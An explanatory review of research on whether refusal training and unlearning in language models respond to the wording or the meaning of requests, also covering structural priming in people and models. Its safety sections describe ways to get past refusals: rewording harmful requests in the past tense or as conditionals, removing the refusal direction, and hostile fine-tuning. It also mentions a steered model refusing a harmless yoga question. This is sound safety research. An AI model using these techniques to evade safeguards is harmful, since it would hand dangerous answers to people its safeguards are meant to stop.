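# Does safety fine-tuning attach to sentence structure or to meaning?

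## Refusal training, unlearning, and how to tell wording from meaning

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it further to turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT. Part of that training, called refusal training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A related technique, unlearning, aims to remove chosen knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. Both can work on the sentences developers test but fail when someone rewords the same request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that attacks on safeguards had become harder, but that users could still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request.

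A gardener would give much the same answer to "Explain how to graft an apple tree," "How did people graft apple trees?" and "If someone wanted to graft an apple tree, how would they do it?" But when the topic is one a model ought to refuse, it can refuse the command and still answer the same request in the past tense. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) found that conditionals drew even more harmful answers than the past tense did from all 16 models tested.

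The training might have attached refusal to the form of the sentence, meaning how it is built and worded, including its tense, word order, language, and whether it is a command or a question. It might have attached refusal to what the sentence means. It might well have done some of both, in which case it would be useful to know how much each contributes.

### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Most companies publish little about how they do this. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published everything for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens,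 then trained on 100 billion tokens of text selected for subjects such as mathematics and code, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to help them handle long documents. By this point a model has been trained on nearly every way of phrasing an English sentence, but it doesn't yet consistently answer questions, let alone refuse them.

Everything after that is post-training, which usually has several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts with good responses and train it to produce similar responses. In preference training, they give it two responses to the same prompt and make the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and developers use a score to reward or penalise them. The score can come from people's preferences or, where there is a right answer, from an automatic check. For the larger Olmo model, base training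 took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. Post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

Developers train models to refuse during the steps just described, rather than in a separate stage, by mixing in harmful requests with refusals as the right response. Klerings and colleagues report that about one in ten examples in the supervised data for Tulu 3, another open model from the Allen Institute, concerns safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) describe the purpose as letting a model decline some requests instead of complying indiscriminately. They also count it as refusal when a model turns down a question as too vague or beyond its abilities. Here, "refusal" means only turning down harmful requests or harmless ones that the model mistakes for harmful.

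Refusal training gives the model a limited number of harmful requests, each worded in a particular way and paired with a refusal. Nothing in the procedure specifies which property of the request should trigger the refusal. If almost all the harmful examples are commands, then "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful commands" fit the examples almost equally well. Only harmful requests that aren't commands can distinguish the two rules.

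### Unlearning

Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place. Unlearning tries to remove it. Developers might want a model to lose somebody's personal data, a copyrighted book or details useful for making weapons, but retraining from scratch without that text would mean repeating the 47 days of training.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) give the standard definition of unlearning in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. The forget set is the part of the training data whose influence should be removed, and unlearning succeeds if the resulting model behaves much like one trained from scratch on everything except that set. The retain set is a part whose influence should stay, and developers often train on it during unlearning to protect the model's general performance. A simple unlearning method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights on the forget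 set in the opposite direction from normal training, so that the model becomes worse at predicting those texts.

Under this demanding standard, the wording of a request should not matter, because a model that never saw a fact cannot supply it in reply to a command, a question, or a question in French. If an unlearned model gives the fact when asked in a new way, it has not unlearned the fact, however it responds to the original question. Yoon and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which rephrasing or translating a question brought back supposedly forgotten information. Further training can also bring it back. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning are still consistently enough to undo safety fine-tuning and the best available unlearning methods.

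There is no such clear standard for refusal. A developer may well want the model to discuss the history of a poison but withhold the recipe, and somebody has to decide whether a given rewording is the same request.

### Activations, directions and probes

A model's behaviour does not always show what it is responding to, so researchers also examine its internal computations. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. A list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. As in three dimensions, researchers can average points, measure the distances between them, and find the direction along which two groups of points differ.

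Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this for refusal. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations just before the model began its response, and subtracted one average from the other:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless ones

This gives one candidate direction for each layer and position, and they kept the one that affected refusals most while disturbing everything else least. They did this in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they added the direction to a model's activations during harmless requests, the model refused them. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the direction from the activations, models answered many harmful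 requests they had previously refused.

When the researchers changed the difference between the two averages, refusal changed with it, in both directions, in every model they tried. This shows more than a correlation, because changing something that merely accompanies refusal would not change refusal itself.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified a direction for harmfulness that is separate from the refusal direction, which people had often assumed was the model's representation of harm. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction makes a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful. A push along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's assessment of the instruction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, they took the harmfulness direction from the end of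 the instruction and the refusal direction from the tokens that follow it.

The claim that a single direction controls refusal also needs qualification. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used a different search method and found several independent directions that each control refusal, as well as cone-shaped regions in which every direction does. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests, ranging from hate speech to questions with information missing. Many pairs were far from parallel, with typical values of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet pushing along any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, harmful and harmless. The directions differed mostly in how the model refused, such as by citing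 policy or asking for clarification.

The 2024 result therefore survives in a weaker form. There is something like a dial for refusal, which researchers can turn in several ways, and it is separate from whatever inside the model detects harm. This separation is useful for studying wording because it distinguishes two reasons a reworded request might get past a refusal. The model may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The model's response alone doesn't show which happened.

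Researchers use probes to tell wording from meaning. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something about a text, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. Training the probe does not change the model. If the probe predicts accurately, the activations must contain information correlated with what it predicts.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the internal activations of models from three families to separate harmful from harmless requests. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on new examples from the same collections, but scored between 0 and 43% on harmful requests from two collections they had not been trained on. A classifier that only counts words and short word sequences, without using the model's internal activations, usually scored above 95% on the familiar collections. The probes had apparently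 learned what the training collections looked like. A probe can follow wording as easily as a refusal can, so a high score on familiar data is no evidence that it has detected meaning.

The same caution applies to the refusal direction. It is the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless instructions, so it reflects every way the two sets differ on average, including any difference in style.

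### Two tests

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from one of two basic experiments for separating form from meaning.

The first keeps the meaning and changes the form. Klerings and colleagues started with 100 harmful requests, all commands, and 100 harmless ones on similar topics. They had another language model rewrite each request in seven other forms and inspected samples of every form by hand. The forms vary in grammatical mood (command, question, statement or conditional), tense, and voice (active or passive). One more form turns the main verb into a noun, as in "the grafting of an apple tree". If refusal follows meaning alone, the model should refuse all eight versions equally often.

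This test is easy to get slightly wrong because rewording a request often changes several features of its form at once. Turning a command into a question about the past changes both mood and tense, so if the model starts to answer, either change might be responsible. Klerings and colleagues therefore added the same question in the present tense. Comparing the command with the present-tense question shows the effect of mood, and comparing the two questions shows the effect of tense.

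A harder problem is that rewording a request always changes its meaning somewhat. "How did people graft apple trees?" could come from a historian, while "Explain how to graft an apple tree" sounds like someone with a tree. Both requests have the same topic and call for roughly the same information, but they suggest different people with different plans. Careful paraphrasing can't remove this difference, because tense and mood help convey who is asking and why.

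The other test keeps the form and changes the meaning. For example, "Explain how to graft an apple tree" becomes "Explain how to tune a grand piano", which has the same grammar and about the same length. Wang and colleagues ran a version of this test on their probes. They had a model replace the harmful content of each request with innocent content while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. A probe that detects harm should classify these requests as harmless. The probes did so for between 8 and 37% of them and flagged the rest as malicious. When the researchers paraphrased the innocent requests to remove the characteristic phrasing, the score rose to between 83 and 100% in the collections they report. The requests were harmless both before and after paraphrasing, so the improvement came from the change in phrasing.

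A similar test of wording versus meaning applies to unlearning. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model that should forget an invented woman's employer. Researchers can train the unlearned model further on a sentence about where she lives, which shares the topic but not the form, or on one that names someone else's employer in the same construction. They then check which sentence leads the model to name her employer again.

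Each experiment is of little use without the other. Suppose a model refuses a harmful command but answers the same request phrased as a question. Form evidently affects refusal, but meaning may affect it too. A model that refused on form alone would also refuse harmless commands, such as one to explain how to graft apple trees, and its developers would quickly notice. Refusal probably depends on both harmful content and familiar form, and researchers have to vary both to detect this.

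### Four explanations for a failure

If a model fails under rewording, there are at least four possible explanations. People are quick to conclude that its safety training attached to syntax, but that is only one of them.

The first explanation is that the model learned a structural cue. Refusals went together with commands in the training data, so the model came to treat the grammar of a command as one signal to refuse. If this is right, some representation inside the model should track grammatical form, and changing that representation without changing the request's wording should change whether the model refuses.

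Alternatively, the rewording may have changed the implied purpose. A question about the past suggests curiosity and a conditional suggests a thought experiment, so the model is more lenient because the asker seems more innocent. In that case, refusal does follow meaning, broadly defined. The model may still be too lenient, since the answer can be just as dangerous whoever asks, but that would be an error of judgement. Klerings and colleagues raise a similar possibility when they suggest that commands and plain statements may express harmful intent more explicitly than other forms do. A good test is to change the form but keep the purpose, for example by switching from active to passive. If that affects refusal as much as the past tense does, implied purpose is probably not the full explanation.

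Another possible explanation is that the training covered too few forms of any kind. Refusal would then extend only to requests worded somewhat like the training examples, and misspellings, slang or verse would get past it just as a conditional does. The post-training data are certainly lopsided. In all three stages for Olmo 3, more than 80% of the prompts that Klerings and colleagues classified end in a command. Narrow coverage is hard to distinguish from reliance on a structural cue, because more varied training examples should fix both. Failures should follow one grammatical feature if the model relies on a structural cue, but appear wherever the wording is unusual if coverage is too narrow.

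The last possibility is that the model misses the harm because it understands the new form less well. This is most plausible for translation, since models still perform worse in languages with little text in their training data. If this explanation is right, answers to harmless requests in the same form should also get worse, which the other explanations don't predict. It seems doubtful for ordinary English. Klerings and colleagues trained a probe only on commands, and it identified harmful requests with about 70% accuracy and did about as well on the other seven forms. Chance is 50%, so the probe is fairly imprecise, but its results show no sign that harm becomes harder to detect when the grammar changes.

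These explanations do not exclude each other. A past-tense question in Swahili could fail for all of them at once.

### Counting failures

Most experiments report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request on one try and answer it on another, and researchers have to decide how many times to try each request. ASR with no further label often means one try. For ASR@10, researchers try each request ten times and count it as a success if any of the tries produces a harmful answer.

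Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much this choice matters. Say a request succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. It fails on one try with probability 1 − p and on all k tries with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 10% and ten tries, that is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With p = 1% it is about 10%.

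| Chance per try | Chance of at least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

If a model answers a harmful command 1% of the time and the same request phrased as a question 10% of the time, the gap is nine percentage points per try but about 55 points in ASR@10. At higher rates, ASR@10 understates the change. A rise from 20% to 50% per try is a serious deterioration, but it adds only 11 points. ASR@10 is sensible to measure because a determined user can ask ten times, but it doesn't measure how much more often the model answers.

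An average ASR@10 also can't be converted back into an average success rate per try, because requests differ in how often they succeed. For 100 requests with an average success rate of 10% per try, ASR@10 is 65% if each request succeeds 10% of the time, but only 10% if ten always succeed and the other ninety never do. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in two Llama 2 models. As they made the models' choice of words more random, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% over most of the range, while the rate for at least one success in 49 tries climbed. More requests had moved from practically no chance of success to a small one, and a small chance per try makes at least one success in 49 tries likely.

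Attack success rates aren't comparable when the attacks get different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own attack, which had 392 tries per request, and 31% for a rival, which had one. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once 98% of the time. Experiments on wording must therefore give the original request as many tries as the reworded one.

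A person, or more often another model, must also judge which answers are harmful. If the judge catches a share T of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share F of the others, then when the true rate of harmful answers is a, the measured rate will average T × a + F × (1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because T and F differ between the systems, one appears to have a rate of 46% and the other 60%. This could easily affect a test of wording, since a question about the past may produce an answer that reads like a history lesson, and the judge may be better or worse at assessing those than step-by-step instructions.

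The test prompts can also be flawed. In one widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about how subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model can answer without breaking any sensible rule. They judged that only one of the ten prompts on political activities clearly violated the policy it was meant to violate. An answer still counts as a successful attack even when the prompt doesn't clearly violate a policy.

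Klerings and colleagues checked their judge, a model called WildGuard, against human labels on 120 responses and found about 92% agreement. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard labeled the response a refusal and the human labeled it an answer, so the success rates they report are more likely to be too low than too high.

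## Structural priming in people and language models

Refusal can attach to sentence structure only if a model represents structure separately from the words that fill it, and only if that representation affects what the model writes. Long before language models existed, psychologists were asking whether both are true of people. Most speakers have little idea which structures they use, so instead of asking them, researchers rely on structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered, or to expect it more readily. Researchers present one sentence, the prime, and see whether its structure affects the next one, the target.

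### Bock's experiment

English has two common ways to describe giving something to someone. "The woman gave the book to the man" is a prepositional dative, and "The woman gave the man the book" is a double-object dative. They mean nearly the same thing and use nearly the same words, so the speaker's choice between them is mostly a choice of structure.

In 1986 the psychologist Kathryn Bock had people hear and repeat a sentence, then describe a picture of an unrelated event. People were more likely to use a prepositional dative for a picture of a boy handing a girl a valentine after repeating one about an inspector offering someone a deal, even though another structure would also have fitted the picture (Favier and Huettig, 2021, *Long-term written language experience affects grammaticality judgements and usage but not priming*).

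This doesn't show that structure was responsible. Two prepositional datives share the word "to", have a similar rhythm, and both describe a thing ending up with a person. Any of these similarities might have produced the effect. In 1990 Bock and Helga Loebell set out to separate these possibilities.

Researchers can separate structure from other possible causes of priming by comparing sentences that match in one respect and differ in another. "The girl rode a bicycle to the library" has the same structure as "The girl gave a bicycle to the library", but the library is a destination in the first and a recipient in the second. If the "rode" sentence also primes datives, the idea of giving can't be the cause. "Tom took a chair to mend" sounds much like "Tom took a chair to Ben", but its structure is different because a verb follows "to". If the "mend" sentence fails to prime datives, neither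 the word "to" nor the rhythm is enough to cause priming. According to OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, Bock and Loebell's controls for prepositions, rhythm and meaning isolated an effect of structure itself.

### The size of the effect

Mahowald, James and colleagues (2016), in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production*, combined the results of 73 papers with more than 5,000 participants. No single experiment had more than 144. They measured priming with an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

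odds ratio = odds of using the structure after the prime ÷ odds of using it without the prime

In their example, people use the passive 34% of the time after a passive prime and 20% after an active one. The odds of a passive are 0.34/0.66 (about 0.52) after a passive prime and 0.20/0.80 (0.25) after an active one, so the odds ratio is about 2.1.

The average odds ratio was 1.67 when the prime and target shared no important words and 3.26 when they did. Suppose a speaker normally uses a structure half the time, which means odds of 1. Without shared words, priming raises the odds to 1.67 and the probability to 1.67/2.67, or about 63%. With shared words, it raises the probability to 3.26/4.26, or about 77%. For a structure that speakers normally use 20% of the time, the same ratios give probabilities of about 29% and 45%.

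Priming only modestly shifts which structure people choose. When they would otherwise choose two structures equally often, they still choose the unprimed one more than a third of the time after a prime that shares no words with the target.

Researchers call the extra effect of shared words the lexical boost. They usually produce it by repeating the verb, for example "gave" in both sentences. Structural priming evidently occurs without shared words, but shared words make it much stronger.

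The evidence that priming exists is stronger than the evidence about most of its details. Mahowald and colleagues estimated that experiments testing whether a structure primes at all had, on average, an 82% chance of detecting a real effect (their statistical power). They estimated only 53% for experiments on what strengthens or weakens priming.

### Leftover activation or learning

Priming in people has two main explanations. According to the residual-activation account, hearing a structure activates its mental representation, and some activation remains when the speaker plans the next sentence, which makes the structure easier to select. The activation soon fades, so priming should be short-lived. If structures are linked to verbs, repeating the verb also activates the link, which explains the lexical boost.

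According to the error-based-learning account, listeners constantly predict what comes next. When a sentence differs from the prediction, the error slightly changes the connections that the listener uses to turn messages into structures. Children learn grammar by the same process, which continues throughout life. In 2006 Chang, Dell and Bock built a computer model that learned grammar this way. They left learning on while the model processed a prime, and the resulting small changes were enough to produce priming.

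Researchers can test these accounts by putting other sentences between the prime and the target. *The Persistence of Structural Priming* (Bock and Griffin, 2000) found priming across as many as ten intervening sentences, which is difficult to explain with activation that fades quickly. But when people completed written sentences in an earlier experiment by Branigan, Pickering and Cleland, one intervening sentence was enough to remove the effect. *Syntactic priming in spoken production* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2000) compared spoken completions after no delay, a silent delay or an intervening sentence. Priming was about equally strong in all three cases, so the rapid decay may have come from the written task. Favier and Huettig cite another study that found priming a week later.

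People with anterograde amnesia quickly forget new facts but can still learn skills, such as how to play a new piano piece. OECS reports that they also show structural priming, even though they remember the prime sentences poorly. Structural priming therefore doesn't depend mainly on conscious memory of the prime sentence.

In experiments by Hartsuiker and colleagues, described in *The role of explicit memory in syntactic persistence*, structural priming remained robust across six intervening trials, but the lexical boost had largely disappeared after two. This suggests that priming comes from slow learning and the boost from short-term memory of the prime's words. However, according to *Structural Priming Treatment in Aphasia*, more recent studies with finer measurements have detected effects of shared words after several intervening sentences, so a single learning mechanism could explain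 both.

Error-based learning also predicts an inverse frequency effect, in which rarer structures prime more strongly. A listener who expects a double-object dative and hears one has little to learn, but an unexpected structure produces a larger error and therefore a larger adjustment. People show this pattern in experiments, but it isn't decisive evidence for error-based learning, because Favier and Huettig describe an activation account that also predicts it. On that account, a common structure is already highly active at rest, so the same input raises its activation less.

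The evidence from long delays and amnesia suggests that learning explains at least part of structural priming. The two accounts are compatible, and many researchers accept parts of both.

### Priming between a bilingual's languages

Primes in another language offer a stricter test because the prime and target share few or no words. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) collects several such experiments. In one, by Hartsuiker and colleagues (2004), 24 Spanish-English bilinguals used more English passives after Spanish passives than after Spanish active sentences. Loebell and Bock tested datives with 48 German-English bilinguals and found small effects in both directions.

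Priming between languages seems most reliable when the prime is in a person's first language and the target is in their second. In the opposite direction, the effect is often smaller, and sometimes researchers don't find it. Still, shared vocabulary can hardly explain how a Spanish passive primes an English one, so bilinguals must either use one representation for both structures or have closely linked representations.

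### Measuring priming in a model

Language models assign a probability to every possible next token, so researchers don't need to wait for a model to describe a picture. They can give it a prime and calculate the probability of a chosen target sentence. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, defined the priming effect as

log P(target | matching prime) − log P(target | alternative prime)

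The two primes differ only in structure. A result of zero means the prime's structure did not affect the target's probability. With natural logarithms, a result of 0.7 means the target was about twice as probable after the matching prime as after the other one.

They built about 1.3 million pairs of primes and targets from templates, using datives and active and passive sentences. In the basic set, a prime and its target shared no nouns or verbs, and their content words were unrelated in meaning. Where possible, small words such as prepositions also differed. For example, a prime in which a pilot buys a pie *for* an attorney might be paired with a target in which a professor sends tea *to* a band. For each structure, they used 1,500 targets with ten primes each.

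Most of the GPT-2, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo models tested showed some priming for most structures, but only GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL showed it for all four. In GPT-2 Large, the target sentence was more probable after a prime with the same structure than after one with the alternative structure in 60.5% of cases for actives, 81.0% for passives, 65.4% for prepositional datives and 72.1% for double-object datives. If structure had no effect, these figures should be near 50%.

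Some of the other models only appeared to show priming. In the small version of DialoGPT, passive primes made both passive and active targets more probable. A positive result for one structure therefore isn't convincing without a result for the alternative structure.

The remaining experiments tested how much GPT-2 Large's representation of structure depends on other factors. Priming was stronger when the prime and target had the same verb or verbs with similar meanings. For active sentences and double-object datives, the largest boost came from shared function words such as "the" and "was". In people, by contrast, structural priming doesn't depend on repeated function words.

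Priming also weakened when the prime was grammatical but absurd, such as a sentence in which an iron throws a hero to some chocolate. It fell for passives and double-object datives and became slightly negative for the other two structures. Absurd sentences still prime people, so structure seems more closely tied to meaning in GPT-2 Large than in people.

The model seems to track more than the syntactic template, the sequence of parts of speech that different words can fill. Sinclair and colleagues added phrases such as "with a red bag" to one or both sentences, so that the templates no longer matched but the overall structures did. Priming fell in several conditions but stayed positive in all of them. This suggests that the model also had some representation of how phrases fit together.

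Distance and repetition affected the model much as they affect people. Priming weakened as more sentences separated the prime from the target, especially for datives, and strengthened steadily as the number of matching primes rose from one to five.

### Lopsided priming in larger models

Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, repeated the dative experiment with GPT-2 Large and with Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models of about seven billion parameters, including post-trained versions such as Llama 2 Chat. The newer models had a stronger bias towards one structure than GPT-2. Targets that showed strong priming as double-object datives tended to show weak or reversed priming as prepositional datives, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.77. Only 26 to 38% of items showed positive priming for both structures.

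Part of this bias comes from how priming is measured. "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" both begin with "The girl gave the". Those four words fit either structure, so any effect of the prime on them counts in favour of one structure and equally against the other. Jumelet and colleagues therefore measured priming only from the point where the sentences diverge. In Llama 2 Chat, this weakened the correlation from −0.76 to −0.52, so much of the bias remained.

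Shared words made priming in the language models stronger and more balanced. In a statistical model fitted to 30,000 items, word overlap was the strongest predictor of priming, especially when the sentences shared a verb, a preposition or a determiner such as "the". Similarity of meaning had a weaker effect. Together, all the factors explained only about a quarter of the variation in priming.

The influence of prepositions makes it harder to treat model priming as evidence of abstract grammar. If a model predicts a prepositional dative mainly because it has just processed the word "to", it is using a word as a cue. This can't explain the smaller effect in the basic set of sentences, where the prime and target share no words, but that set also gives the least balanced results. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) cites later work that found a similar gap between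 models and people, with models predicting human priming less well when the prime and target share function words.

Like people, the models showed an inverse frequency effect. More surprising primes had stronger effects, and so did primes that put a verb in its less common structure. Most verbs in these models favoured prepositional datives, which may be why double-object datives showed more priming. People usually show more priming for prepositional datives.

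### Priming between languages in models

Michaelov and colleagues gave the sentences from the bilingual experiments to seven multilingual models with between 564 million and 13 billion parameters. For each prime, they calculated the probabilities of two targets and divided one by the sum of both. If a model assigns a probability of 0.04 to a prepositional target and 0.01 to its double-object version, the prepositional share is 80%. Priming occurs when this share is higher after a prepositional prime than after a double-object one.

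All seven models showed priming within Dutch, Greek and Mandarin. Most models showed statistically significant priming between languages in eight of the twelve sets of sentences. The results were strongest between Dutch and English. Only one model had a significant effect from German to English, and only one from English to Polish. The weak German results may reflect the small effects in the original human experiment. Polish and Greek have more varied word endings and freer word order than English, which might make priming harder for these models.

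Two of the models, from the PolyLM family, did not have Greek among their training languages. As expected, they showed no priming between Greek and English, but they did show it within Greek. Michaelov and colleagues think word overlap is the likely explanation, because every Greek passive in the set contained the same function word. A model could show priming within Greek by assigning higher probability to a word that had just appeared, even if it had learned no Greek grammar. Priming between languages is better evidence for abstract structure because it largely rules out this explanation.

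Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models*, studied how soon crosslingual priming appears. They trained a small model on Dutch alone for 500,000 steps, then on a mixture of Dutch and English. Significant priming from Dutch to English emerged 120 steps after the switch, when the model had processed fewer than a million of an eventual six billion English tokens. Dutch and English are closely related, so more distant languages may take longer. But the model clearly didn't have to learn English grammar from scratch before a Dutch sentence could affect its predictions about an English one.

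Another possible explanation is that a model learns that one structure tends to follow another, without having a common representation for both. Sentences with similar structures often occur near each other, and some training text switches between languages. Michaelov and colleagues consider this explanation less plausible between languages than within one, but they don't rule it out. Either way, similarity of structure affects the output. Whether refusal also carries over from one language to another is a separate question.

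### Priming in generated text

The experiments so far measured the probabilities of sentences that the researchers had chosen. A model writing freely can produce many other sentences, most of which aren't datives. Pucci and colleagues let seven base models, which had not been through post-training, finish sentences themselves. Each prompt was a prime followed by the beginning of a sentence, such as "The student sent the". A trained classifier then labelled each completed sentence as a prepositional dative, a double-object dative or neither.

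The table gives averages over the seven models, calculated from the rates that Pucci and colleagues report.

| Before the unfinished sentence | Prepositional datives | Double-object datives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 3% |
| A sentence that isn't a dative | 9% | 3% |
| A dative with the other structure | 20% | 4% |
| A dative with the same structure, unrelated content | 27% | 9% |
| A dative with the same structure and a repeated noun | 33% | 21% |

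The important comparison is between the third and fourth rows. Any dative prime makes later datives more likely, perhaps because it makes sentences about people handing things over more likely. A prime with the same structure adds another seven percentage points for prepositional datives and about five for double-object datives. These additional gains are due to structure, and they appeared in all seven models.

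Priming increased prepositional datives by more percentage points, but it roughly doubled double-object datives, a larger relative increase that fits the inverse frequency effect.

The models can also be roughly compared with people. Mahowald and colleagues excluded responses that used neither structure where they could. With the same exclusion, 86% of the models' datives were prepositional after a prepositional prime and 69% after a double-object one, an odds ratio of nearly 3. The human average without shared words is 1.67. That average pools many structures and tasks, so this is weak evidence that models are more susceptible to priming than people, but they don't seem less susceptible.

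In the last row, the unfinished sentence repeats a noun from the prime. If the prime describes someone giving a toy to a man, the next sentence might begin "The man sent the". The rate for double-object datives more than doubles. Pucci and colleagues describe this as an effect of coherence, because the second sentence continues the story of the first. But they acknowledge that, because a word is also repeated, their experiment can't separate coherence from an ordinary lexical boost. Another experiment could do so by continuing the story with a pronoun or synonym, or by repeating the noun in an unrelated story.

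Completions that reused the structure of the prime also tended to share more words and meaning with it. Some of the word overlap is automatic, since a second prepositional dative will usually contain another "to" or "for". The link between reused structure and shared meaning was weaker for double-object datives after unrelated primes.

The exact rates are uncertain because the classifier, which agreed with human labels on 86 to 90% of completions, caught only about six in ten of the double-object datives. Pucci and colleagues also labelled 2,700 completions from three models by hand. In these, unrelated prepositional primes raised the rate of prepositional datives from 6 to 15%, 11 to 19% and 6 to 22% compared with no prime, but only the last increase was statistically reliable. Unrelated double-object primes had almost no effect, but repeating a noun clearly raised the double-object rate,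 from 7 to 21% in one model and from 4 to 18% in another. The hand-labelled results agree with the larger experiment about the influence of words and coherence, but give weaker support to the influence of structure alone.

### From priming to safety training

A probe can detect information that a model never uses, whereas priming tests whether structure affects the output. Researchers change the structure of the prime, keep its content the same, and see the output change. These models can therefore use structure as a feature. Its effect is partly independent of words, since it occurs when the prime and target share no words and even when they are in different languages, but shared words and sensible content make it much stronger.

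Refusal doesn't necessarily depend on this feature. Models can presumably detect many properties of a request that don't affect whether they refuse it. Priming is an effect of one sentence's structure on the structure of the next, whereas the safety failure at issue would require a request's structure to affect whether the model answers it. Pucci and colleagues suggest that their results may matter for how the wording of a query affects safety, but they didn't measure refusals.

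Priming also differs from refusal training and unlearning, which change the model's weights for every later conversation. A prime leaves the weights unchanged and influences the model only while it is in the context, the text the model is currently processing.

For people, error-based learning would close much of this gap. If Chang, Dell and Bock are right, a prime is a very small amount of training, so evidence that a structure primes would also be evidence that lasting learning operates on that structure. However, Favier and Huettig tested 161 Dutch speakers with different levels of literacy and found that long-term experience with written language affected which datives people used but had no detectable effect on how strongly they were primed.

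The argument is weaker for models. The inverse frequency effect suggests error-based learning, but the models in these experiments showed it without updating their weights. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that when people adapt to surprising structures, they leave a pattern in the text they write, which models learn during pretraining. A model can then reproduce the results of human learning without learning in that way itself. Sinclair and colleagues found another hint that priming comes from patterns in text. Two older models trained on sentences in shuffled order showed no notable priming, and they couldn't have learned from those sentences that neighbouring sentences tend to be alike.

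Fine-tuning, by contrast, is driven by error. OECS notes that the learning mechanism proposed for human priming is related to the algorithms that train systems such as ChatGPT. So models have both processes, but the experiments above mostly test the process that safety training doesn't use.

An earlier study by Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) comes closer to safety fine-tuning because it updated a model's weights between the prime and the target. According to Sinclair and colleagues, the study fine-tuned the model on sentences with one structure, then checked whether its predictions improved more for new sentences with that structure than for sentences with the alternative. Jumelet and colleagues count it among the studies that found priming. Sinclair and colleagues have doubts about the measure, because the size of the improvement depends on how well the model predicted each sentence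 before fine-tuning, and the correction for this relies on assumptions that failed in their own data. Still, the study suggests that a change in weights can generalise to new sentences with the same structure, although learning to expect a structure is different from learning to refuse requests that have it.

English often marks questions, conditionals and tense with function words such as "did", "if" and "would". Since models are so sensitive to repeated function words, a refusal that seems to depend on grammatical mood might depend largely on a few of these words. Changing the sentence structure while keeping the function words, or changing the function words while keeping the structure, would help show which one the refusal depends on.

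Datives would allow a direct test. One could train two copies of a model to refuse the same harmful requests, phrased as prepositional datives for one copy and as double-object datives for the other, and then test both copies on both structures. A request's implied purpose would be almost the same in either structure, so if each copy refused requests more often in the structure it was trained on, refusal would have attached partly to structure. None of these priming studies tried this, though experiments on the return of unlearned facts do vary the structure of training sentences.

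## Requests put in the past tense

Interest in how grammar affects refusal largely began with an experiment on tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025, first released in 2024) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request also refuse it when it is rephrased as a question about the past. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so their success rates are now of historical interest, but later studies have reused the method and the results still have no settled explanation.

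### The experiment

The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 harmful requests covering ten kinds of harm, such as fraud and harassment. Klerings and colleagues later used the same 100 requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, rewrote each request as a question in the past tense. For example, it might turn the harmless request "Write a guide to grafting apple trees" into "How did people graft apple trees in the 2010s?"

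Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them got a harmful answer. They left out other known tricks because they wanted to expose a gap in refusal training rather than build the strongest possible attack.

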